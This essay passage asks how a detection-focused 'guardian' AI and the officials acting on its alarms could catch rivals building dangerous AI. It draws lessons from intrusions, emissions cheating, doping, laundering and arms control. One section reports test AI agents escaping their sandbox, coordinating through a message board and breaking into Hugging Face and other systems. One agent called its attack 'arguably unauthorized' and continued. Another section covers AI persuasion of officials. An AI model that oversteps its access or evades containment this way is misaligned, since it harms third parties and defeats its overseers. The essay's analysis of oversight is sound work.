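Signatures were little help, because the group relied mainly on valid accounts and on administrative tools already present in its victims' networks. In their 2023 advisory, the agencies list commands for defenders to look for, but warn that the same commands occur in legitimate work. An anomaly detector could in principle flag unusual activity on an administrator's account. That would require the organisation to have kept logs and to know what its administrators normally did, and many organisations had not kept enough logs.

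Some victims learned of the intrusion only from outsiders. In November 2023, the FBI telephoned a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, to tell it that it had been hacked. The security company Dragos later found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days.

The intruders' aim was unclear even after they were found, because they had mostly done nothing but keep their access. The agencies noted that water and power companies hold few secrets worth stealing, and that the group seemed interested in reaching the equipment that runs physical processes. They inferred that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis or conflict, though it had not yet done so. A guardian AI that could not infer this plan might report the same intrusions as ordinary spying and give them too little priority, unless its designers had set a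 rule that any unauthorised access to such equipment is urgent.

### AI agents that entered outside systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered other organisations' systems. The best-documented case is the break-in that Hugging Face detected that July. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The tests ran in a closed environment that was supposed to have no open internet access, but agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

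The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 separate actions. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed.

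Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days and disclosed it on 16 July, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI did not know either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it show how much its staff had already seen:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team observed this, but nobody yet understood its wider implications |
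| 27 June | Suspicious scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | A service failure, then signs that agents had taken control of the service | Staff shut the service down, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
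| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and that an OpenAI server's name had come up in its investigation. The companies established the link by comparing their records, without having to work out what the agents were trying to achieve.

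OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though this is easier to see in hindsight. The scanning on 27 June had a plausible innocent explanation, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to hack. The leaders who handled the July incident were also separate from the team that had seen the message board in May, and they did not realise what the agents' messages meant. By then, 40 days had passed since agents first reached the internet.

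OpenAI also had a better detector than the one it used in the tests: the automatic review system from its commercial products. When OpenAI later ran it on some of the agents' records, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. The agents' written reasoning was also revealing. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

The signals at Hugging Face were weaker. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, says each of the agents' early probes was too minor for anyone to escalate. It recommends decoys such as fake passwords and fake servers. Innocent users have almost no reason to touch a decoy, so an alarm from one is far more likely to be real. Designers can set up decoys in advance, which would suit a guardian that plans poorly.

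The known cases differ widely in how long they took to come to light:

| System entered | Date of entry | Discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | – | 30 July |
| Hugging Face user accounts, by OpenAI's agents | 13 and 26 May | OpenAI's later investigation | 26 August |
| A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance | 18 June | – | Government told on 10 September |
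| Hugging Face's servers, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Four accounts on four online services, by OpenAI's agents | July | OpenAI's investigation | 28 July |

Anadolu Agency described the first of these cases in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The tests were misconfigured, and a malicious program published by one model ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, and Axios reported that Meta had disclosed a similar case from its own testing. OpenAI found no evidence connecting its agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May to the July attack.

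The Australian government heard about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened, so Hugging Face's much faster discovery may be unusual. However, these agents were trying to finish tests, not to stay hidden for years, and a rival that wanted secrecy would presumably be harder to catch.

### How often somebody recorded the signal but did not understand it

The public record is detailed enough to judge four networks or groups of networks: those of SolarWinds' customers, those Volt Typhoon entered, OpenAI's and Hugging Face's. At SolarWinds' customers and OpenAI, somebody noticed and investigated a real signal weeks or months before anyone understood it. Hugging Face's system correctly interpreted its signals within days. Some Volt Typhoon victims lacked the necessary logs, and others had logs in which the intruders looked like administrators.

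Two out of four cases can't tell us how often this happens in general. These cases are well known partly because somebody missed something, and investigators who already know the answer can find warning signs in almost any set of records. Mandiant does not report how often its clients had an unexplained alarm on file before they discovered an intrusion.

The two clear misreadings had similar causes. People at the Justice Department and Volexity held separate pieces of evidence that would have meant more together, and so did two groups of staff at OpenAI. A guardian that specialises in detection and has access to all the evidence should be good at joining such pieces. OpenAI's decision to let the test continue on 27 June was different because the responders already knew that agents were using a shared service to move around the network. They needed either to foresee where that could lead or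 to follow a rule that such a discovery always stops the test. The rule would have been enough, but it would also have stopped some tests that would have ended harmlessly.

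## Field records of emissions tests, doping controls and money-laundering checks

Carmakers, athletes and money launderers often know what the authorities check for, because the tests and reporting rules are published, whereas intruders in a computer network usually have to guess what the defenders' software detects. Some in each field have used that knowledge to pass the tests while breaking the rules behind them, and the authorities have had to change their detection methods.

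### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, and the United States limits how much a new car may emit. The official test took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. When they realised they could not meet the limit with a car that enough people would want to buy, they installed software that recognised the official test and ran the emissions controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model year 2009 to 2016.

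The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the measurements that exposed the difference. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. They had first checked the cars for faults and found none. Two of the cars also went through the official test at a state laboratory:

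| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the official test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | About 40% of the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it in hills | Not tested |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that cars A and B were Volkswagens. The research was cheap. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, puts its funding at about $69,000 and says that serendipity played a major role.

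The results also depended on the route. On a longer trip between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the limit. But it stayed within the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so a road test confined to those stretches would have missed the problem.

Volkswagen had been selling these cars for about five years when the study appeared, and regulators needed another 18 months to get an explanation. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked increasingly specific questions and ran their own tests, while Volkswagen employees supplied data that pointed to innocent technical causes. Automotive Fleet dates the company's formal admission to 3 September 2015, and EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* dates the agency's notice of violation to 18 September.

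It takes no strategic skill to notice that a car pollutes far more on the road than in the laboratory once both have been measured. The regulators lacked the road measurement, which a fixed rule to test every model in ordinary use would have supplied. Explaining the difference was harder, because the people who knew the real reason kept offering other plausible explanations. The law could have made an explanation unnecessary by applying the limit on the road as well as in the laboratory, so that a car that exceeded it would fail whatever the reason.

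ICCT (2014) reports that the European Union was already preparing to add road tests to its approval of new models. In the United States, the EPA added checks for "defeat devices", its term for software that cheats emissions tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Volkswagen's settlement also requires it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable instruments used to catch it. Even so, ICCT (2020) still lists undiscovered defeat devices among the open questions about real-world emissions.

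### The Athlete Biological Passport

Endurance athletes can improve their performance by increasing the number of red cells in their blood, for instance with the hormone EPO. A direct test looks for the drug itself, but some drugs are detectable for only a short time, especially after low doses. *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* describes an early alternative from cycling and skiing, a rule that barred anyone whose red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. In 1999 the rule removed the leader of the Giro d'Italia, one of cycling's biggest races, the day before the finish. However, when the limit is the same for everyone, an athlete with a naturally low percentage can raise it substantially by doping and still pass.

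The Athlete Biological Passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced in 2009, sets separate limits for each athlete. It starts from the normal range for the population and adjusts that range as the athlete's own results come in. Suppose that red cells make up 45% of the average athlete's blood. Athletes' personal averages have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and one athlete's readings vary from test to test with a standard deviation of 1.5. If an athlete's results average 42%, the range that should contain 99% of innocent readings narrows like this:

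| Earlier tests | Expected range for the next reading |
|---|---|
| None | 36.4% to 53.6% |
| 1 | 37.4% to 47.8% |
| 5 | 37.9% to 46.4% |

A reading of 48% would not break the old rule, but it would stand out after a single earlier test. According to *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples*, the real passport tracks several markers, including haemoglobin concentration and the percentage of young red cells.

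Because the passport looks for the effects of doping, it can raise suspicion about a drug that laboratories cannot yet detect. It also helps officials decide whom to test. *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control* reports that better targeting increased the number of positive results in ordinary tests for EPO and similar drugs. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* counts more than 180 rule violations found through the passport since 2009, but says one of the passport's main limitations is that factors other than doping can affect the markers. Training at altitude, for example, can change an athlete's blood. And if an athlete doped steadily from the first test onwards, the effects would appear in the record as part of that athlete's normal levels.

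It is uncertain whether the passport has reduced doping. In *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (2020), Faiss, Saugy and colleagues expected doping to fall between the 2011 and 2013 world championships, since athletics had adopted the passport in 2011. They analysed 3,683 blood samples, covering every competitor. For each championship, they compared the distribution of blood scores with two simulated distributions, one without doping and one in which everybody took low doses of EPO. If the real distribution lay a fifth of the way from the first to the second, that would suggest that about a fifth of the athletes were doping.

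They estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were doping in 2011 and 15% in 2013, a difference that could be due to chance. Two years may also have been too short for the passport to have its full effect. The method has no comparison group of athletes known to be clean, so the percentages themselves are uncertain. If the estimates are right, about 100 endurance athletes were doping at each championship, and the 180 violations since 2009 are few by comparison.

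Part of this gap is deliberate. Faiss and colleagues explain that anti-doping tests are designed to avoid accusing innocent athletes, even if that means missing guilty ones. The authorities can therefore have good evidence that about one endurance athlete in six is doping without being able to say which ones. Better statistics cannot help if the laboratory protects the cheats, as the Sochi laboratory did at the 2014 Winter Olympics.

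### Money laundering in small payments

Banks in the United States must report any cash transaction above $10,000. To avoid these reports, many launderers divide large sums into smaller payments, which is an everyday form of a distributed project. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that the government responded in 1996 by requiring banks to report "suspicious" activity as well. It deliberately left the word vague so that launderers could not rely on staying below a known line. Making several deposits just under $10,000 can now itself lead to a report.

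Authorities still recover very little criminal money. UN News (2011) reports a United Nations estimate that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that governments seized or froze much less than 1% of illicit money flows. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) estimates that from 2010 to 2014 authorities in the European Union froze or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds and ultimately confiscated 1.1%. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)177* (2024) puts the share frozen in 2020 and 2021 below 2%. Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%* reports that European justice ministers discussed the problem in January 2026.

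All these percentages depend on guesses about total criminal proceeds, and Europol warns that many such totals are "mythical numbers". Between its survey and the Commission's memorandum, the amount frozen each year rose from €2.4 billion to €4.1 billion, but the percentage fell because the estimate of criminal proceeds had nearly doubled. The percentages also measure detection poorly, because a bank may report a payment correctly and criminals may still keep the money if nobody investigates in time or a court releases it.

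### When too many reports hide the guilty

Banks bear the cost of looking for money laundering, so governments fine them for failing to report it. In Takáts's model, large fines can backfire.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 100 of which are laundering. Checking a transfer costs the bank $10, and filing a report costs $100. Its staff correctly judge 90% of the laundering transfers and 90% of the innocent ones. They find 180 transfers suspicious, half of which are laundering. The other 820 look innocent, but 10 of them are laundering.

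The government cannot see what the bank's staff saw. It knows only which transfers the bank reported, and uses this to decide how hard to investigate each one. In Takáts's model, the cost of an investigation rises with the square of its chance of uncovering the truth. I assume costs at which the government's best policy is to make that chance equal to the probability that the transfer is laundering. The results are:

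| | Bank reports only suspicious transfers | Bank reports every transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Reports that concern laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of uncovering the truth about a reported transfer | 50% | 10% |
| Laundering cases prosecuted | 45 | 10 |

The government would also prosecute 10 cases if the bank reported nothing, because reporting every transfer singles out none of them. The government spends less on investigations when it has less idea where to look, but even if its spending stayed the same, it would prosecute only about 21 cases.

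The size of the fine determines which column applies, and only fines between about $25,500 and $670,000 produce useful reports. If the fine is lower, the bank saves money by not checking transfers at all. If it is higher, the bank saves money by spending $100 to report even a transfer that looks innocent. Such a transfer has a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and the government has a 1.2% chance of uncovering it if it is, so the bank has about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being fined for not reporting it.

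If laundering becomes more harmful, the government has reason to investigate unreported transfers harder. This increases the bank's risk of a fine, so the fine has to fall to prevent excessive reporting. In this example, if automation cut the cost of a report to less than about $1.40, no fine could make the bank check its transfers without also making it report them all. Takáts also recommends charging banks a fee for each report, which would solve this problem.

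American records from the time fit the model. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s and reports multiplied, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Changes in prosecutors' priorities could also have produced this pattern. However, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can therefore improve reporting, at least when it is not excessive.

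A guardian could face this problem if governments threatened chip sellers or data-centre owners with huge penalties for failing to report a suspicious customer. In Takáts's model, reports lose their value because they cannot convey everything the bank knows. A guardian with access to the underlying records could rank the customers itself, but it would still miss anything staff had noticed but not written down.

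### Which remedies need foresight

The responses in these fields suggest four remedies for adaptive evasion. A weak planner could run much of each by rule:

| Remedy | What a fixed rule can do | What somebody has to anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests | Choose times and targets at random | Cheating that works whenever the test takes place |
| Varied conditions | Draw conditions at random from ordinary use | Other signs that a test is under way |
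| Records kept over time | Compare each result with earlier ones | Innocent causes of change, and cheating that began before the records |
| Joined-up data | Match payments, owners and dates | Activity that moves to places without records |

Unannounced tests help against doping because the evidence may disappear within days. They would not have caught Volkswagen, because its software recognised the laboratory test whenever it took place. Varying the test conditions addresses this problem, and designers who sample real journeys do not have to imagine how a company might cheat.

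A guardian that specialises in detection is well suited to keeping records over time and combining data. A bank sees only the payments that pass through its own accounts, so a launderer who uses ten banks may look harmless to each. Pooling the banks' records could reveal the pattern, just as pooling signals from the twenty institutes did. The obstacles are often administrative. Project OCP, an earlier study cited by Europol, found that some countries could not always tell which frozen assets were later confiscated, because no reference number linked their databases.

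The next adaptation, moving the activity elsewhere, is harder to handle by rule. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations* (2026) describes work co-written by the economist Alessandro Peri on how rules against laundering in one part of the world can push it into other places and forms. When activity falls in a newly regulated area, a guardian could check for a rise elsewhere, but only where it already has sensors. Someone else would have to work out where else to look.

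Designers can reduce the need for such guesses by measuring what they care about. Road tests measure pollution during actual driving, so a carmaker gains nothing by finding a new way to pass in the laboratory. The athlete biological passport comes close because it measures what doping does to the blood. A guardian could not wait to measure the harm from a dangerous AI system, so it would have to monitor something that every project to build one needs, perhaps large amounts of computing power. Its designers would then have to notice if rivals learned to build such systems with less computing power.

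## From detection to enforcement: how human decisions fail or are manipulated

A guardian that monitors the right thing still depends on someone to act on its alarms. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point about treaties in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?" Negotiators were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Iklé argued that a government thinking of cheating weighs what will happen to it after discovery. If it expects to discourage, avoid or absorb the response, even near-certain detection will not deter it.

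*Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts 2001) compares Iklé’s argument with four decades of experience. Iklé distinguished restorative responses, which return both sides to where they would have been without the treaty, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. Restorative responses deter very little, because a violator gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught. Punitive responses cost the injured side money and may increase the risk of war. Iklé expected governments to find reasons to avoid that expense and risk, and the public to forget the violation quickly.

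If a guardian only closed each illegal data centre it found, its response would be close to restorative. A rival that could afford another data centre would have little reason not to try again.

### A four-step example

Suppose a guardian raises an alarm for 95% of violations. Officials believe a correct alarm 80% of the time. When they believe it, they decide to act 70% of the time, and their action stops the project 60% of the time. These figures are only illustrative. The chance that all four steps succeed is

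0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.32

Improving different steps has very different effects:

| Change | Chance of stopping a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| Alarm improves from 95% to 99% | 33.3% |
| Alarm becomes perfect | 33.6% |
| Effective action improves from 60% to 80% | 42.6% |

Better detection adds about one percentage point and better action adds about eleven, so designers who keep improving the sensors of a guardian that specialises in detection would be working on the step with the least room for improvement.

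A rival can make the same calculation. To halve its risk by hiding better, it would have to cut the probability of detection from 95% to 47.5%. Halving the chance that officials decide to act would also halve the risk, and might require influencing only one or two people.

The later steps also determine how large a penalty has to be. Under Kolokoltsov and colleagues' condition for deterrence, a rival that expects to be stopped 95% of the time will comply if the penalty is just over 5% of the profit. If it expects to be stopped 32% of the time, the penalty must be more than twice the profit, about forty times as large.

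A second alarm would raise the total from 32% to 54% if it gave officials an independent chance to respond. But officials who had a reason to ignore the first alarm usually still have that reason when the second arrives.

### Enforcers who disagree

The UN Security Council is supposed to respond when a state breaks one of the main arms-control treaties. Each of its five permanent members, the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, can veto a decision. If each were 90% likely to support action, independently of the others, all five would do so only 59% of the time.

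In 1991 the council agreed that Iraq must give up its banned weapons before sanctions could end, and it supported the inspectors for several years. Roberts describes how the agreement then broke down. Some permanent members wanted to resume trading in Iraqi oil. Some also believed the United States would keep the sanctions as long as Saddam Hussein was in power, whatever the inspectors found, and American leaders hinted as much. By early 1998 Iraq had divided the council enough to prevent military action.

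Iraq's supporters stopped backing it during another confrontation later that year, and the United States and Britain bombed it in December, just after the inspectors left. The next month, the press reported that American intelligence had used the inspections for spying, which gave Iraq's defenders a good argument against letting the inspectors return. The council took a year to agree on a new inspectorate, which did not enter Iraq until November 2002. Iraq had few banned weapons left by then, so the main harm from the council's division was that nobody could confirm this.

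In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency's chemical analysis pointed to several operations, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans it from having nuclear weapons. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty, and China made clear that it would not accept sanctions.

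The United States then negotiated the Agreed Framework of 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the inspection that might have explained the discrepancy was put off for years. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, thought sanctions had helped bring North Korea to an agreement, and the freeze lasted until 2002. But North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, fourteen years after the inspectors found the discrepancy.

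Roberts also points out that governments are slow to punish a violation that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq. This might be less of a problem with dangerous AI, which could threaten everyone, but only if governments agreed that the danger was real.

Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, used its veto in the UN Security Council to shut down an investigation into chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. The Council had set up a team in 2015 with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify the attackers. On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. Two days later, the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed two more extensions in November,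 and the team closed. The following June, the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible itself. No state has a veto in the OPCW, so the vote restored the investigation, but it could not make the Security Council punish anyone.

### Iran after the alarm

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. In June 2025 the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations for the first time in 20 years, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites immediately afterwards, and the United States joined in. Iran then barred inspectors from the damaged sites. UN sanctions returned that September, but inspectors did not regain access, and a second war began in February 2026.

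On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains that the council was unlikely to act because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, had opposed the resolution. A report under the same procedure in 2006 had led to a series of sanctions, but relations among the permanent members had changed since then.

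The military response also damaged detection. Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% normally used in weapons. The IAEA's director general has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs.

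The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared to it on 12 June 2025. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

Iran argues that it cannot provide safe access to bombed buildings and need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Whatever the merits of these claims, military action followed IAEA findings twice within 18 months, and other governments will have noticed. A guardian that relied on rivals to admit its inspectors would face the same problem, since each alarm that led to an attack would give the next suspect a reason to refuse them entry. Somebody would have to weigh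 that risk before responding to an alarm, which a weak planner would do badly.

### A captured laboratory

Russia ran the laboratory that tested athletes at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, later moved to the United States and in May 2016 told the *New York Times* that he and his staff, helped by Russia's security service, had secretly replaced Russian athletes' incriminating urine samples with clean ones. In July, Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor investigating for the World Anti-Doping Agency, confirmed the scheme. His experts found scratches inside the supposedly tamper-proof bottles of stored samples, and salt levels in the samples that no healthy person could produce. In December he concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in or benefited from a wider cover-up between 2011 and 2015.

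Each athlete's urine had been split between two bottles so that the second could be used to check the first. Both bottles were stored in the same building, so whoever controlled the building controlled both. Sending the second bottle abroad immediately would have made the check independent. Designers could similarly give a guardian fixed rules to keep a copy of every important record where the suspect has no influence and to inspect the checkers as often as the people they check.

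After Russia's doping scheme was exposed, sports officials still had to decide which athletes to punish. The International Olympic Committee disqualified 43 Russian athletes from the Sochi games, but in February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 of them because there was too little evidence against them individually.

### Why honest officials discount warnings

Enforcement can also fail when the enforcers are honest and united. The political scientist Richard Betts concluded in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), a study of surprise attacks, that the worst mistakes were seldom made by the people who collected the information and more often by the leaders who received it. Warnings are usually ambiguous, so leaders tend to interpret them to fit what they already expect. Acting on a warning is expensive, and earlier warnings have often turned out to be wrong. If analysts respond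 by warning more readily, they produce more false alarms, which make leaders less willing to listen.

Israel's experience in 1973 fits this account closely. In the spring, Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, thought an attack was unlikely, but the army raised its readiness anyway, at considerable expense. No attack came, and Zeira's judgement gained credibility.

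Egypt and Syria massed their forces again that autumn. Israel saw the build-up, but Zeira's staff explained the Egyptian part as an exercise, which was plausible because Egypt had held many. They also believed Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft or missiles to hit Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not attack alone. On 1 October a junior intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be cover for a real attack. His superior did not pass the report on.

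Even when Israel's leaders believed a warning, they limited their response. Early on 6 October, a well-placed source convinced them that war would begin that day. They ordered a large mobilisation that morning, but Golda Meir, the prime minister, refused to strike first, partly because she feared losing American support if Israel appeared to have started the war. The attack came at about two in the afternoon.

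A guardian could have passed Siman-Tov's warning directly to the leaders, but they would still have had to agree to pay for another mobilisation a few months after one that had seemed unnecessary.

### Too little trust in alarms, and too much

In a 1995 experiment on false alarms, the psychologists Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave volunteers a demanding task interrupted by alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so if half were real, they answered about half. People who do this without knowing which alarms are real will miss about half of the real ones. When real alarms are rarer, they will miss a larger share.

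People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching simulated luggage images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. For an official reviewing a guardian's alarms, real threats would be as rare as that or rarer.

People can also trust machines too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that was supposed to point out important events. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the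 time.

Wrong advice from an AI system can also mislead professionals. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

These findings are compatible, because people learn to ignore a device that is often wrong and stop checking one that is usually right. In the four-step example, automation bias would make officials more likely to believe correct alarms, but also false ones. They would be less likely to notice anything the guardian had missed, so human review would not be an independent second detector.

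It could help if officials recorded their own judgement of the evidence before seeing the guardian's. The guardian's owners could also mix invented cases with real ones and measure how many the officials get right. Airports test their screeners this way by inserting pictures of weapons into luggage scans.

### Persuasion by AI systems

A rival might also use an AI system to talk officials out of acting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study first released in June, compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. These are the average shifts, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

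| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them, but the system still outperformed them.

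The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

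In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Canvassers from a fundraising company increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

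These experiments do not show that an AI system could talk a minister out of closing a data centre. The participants were paid volunteers who were talking to strangers and had little at stake, whereas a minister has advisers, records to consult and a career to protect. The AI systems' advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the topic. A 14-point shift on an agreement scale does not mean that a decision becomes 14 percentage points less likely.

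Other differences would help the rival. An effect that fades within months still lasts long enough to influence an order that the minister must sign that afternoon. The rival could also approach many officials and would need to succeed only with those whose agreement is essential.

The experiments suggest limiting the length and number of messages a suspect may send to the officials handling its case, a defence that needs no strategic insight. This would remove the advantage of volume but leave the AI system about as persuasive as a coached champion. Labelling messages as AI-generated does not seem to make them less persuasive. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduces its effect, even though nearly all of the chatbot's claims in the study were accurate.

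Designers could instead make the guardian more persuasive, but it would then argue as effectively for its false alarms as for its real ones. A system that can persuade officials is also harder to control.

### Automatic penalties

The usual remedy for hesitant or compromised officials is to make the penalty follow automatically from the alarm. In the four-step example, this removes the two middle steps and raises the chance of stopping a violation from 32% to 57%. But it also removes the people who might have caught a mistake, so in the earlier example of 10 million sites, the guardian would penalise about 1,000 innocent ones.

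The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partly automatic penalty called snapback. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto could block only that vote. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel at United Nations* explains that the aim was to stop any council member from vetoing the penalty.

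Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025. Russia and China replied that the three countries had no right to do so and that the resolution behind the mechanism had expired that October. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the panel of experts that monitored the restored sanctions. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports 11 votes in favour and two abstentions. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every country but concedes that the panel will no longer operate. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) describes an American plan to replace it with a panel outside the Security Council's control.

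Russia had already closed the equivalent panel for North Korea in 2024, which had documented Russia's own violations, according to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026). Snapback avoided a veto in the council, but sanctions reduce trade only if other countries apply them. A guardian's automatic penalty would be similarly weak if it depended on governments that disputed the alarm.

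If a penalty can take effect without anyone's cooperation, the greater danger is that it will be imposed when it shouldn't be. On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

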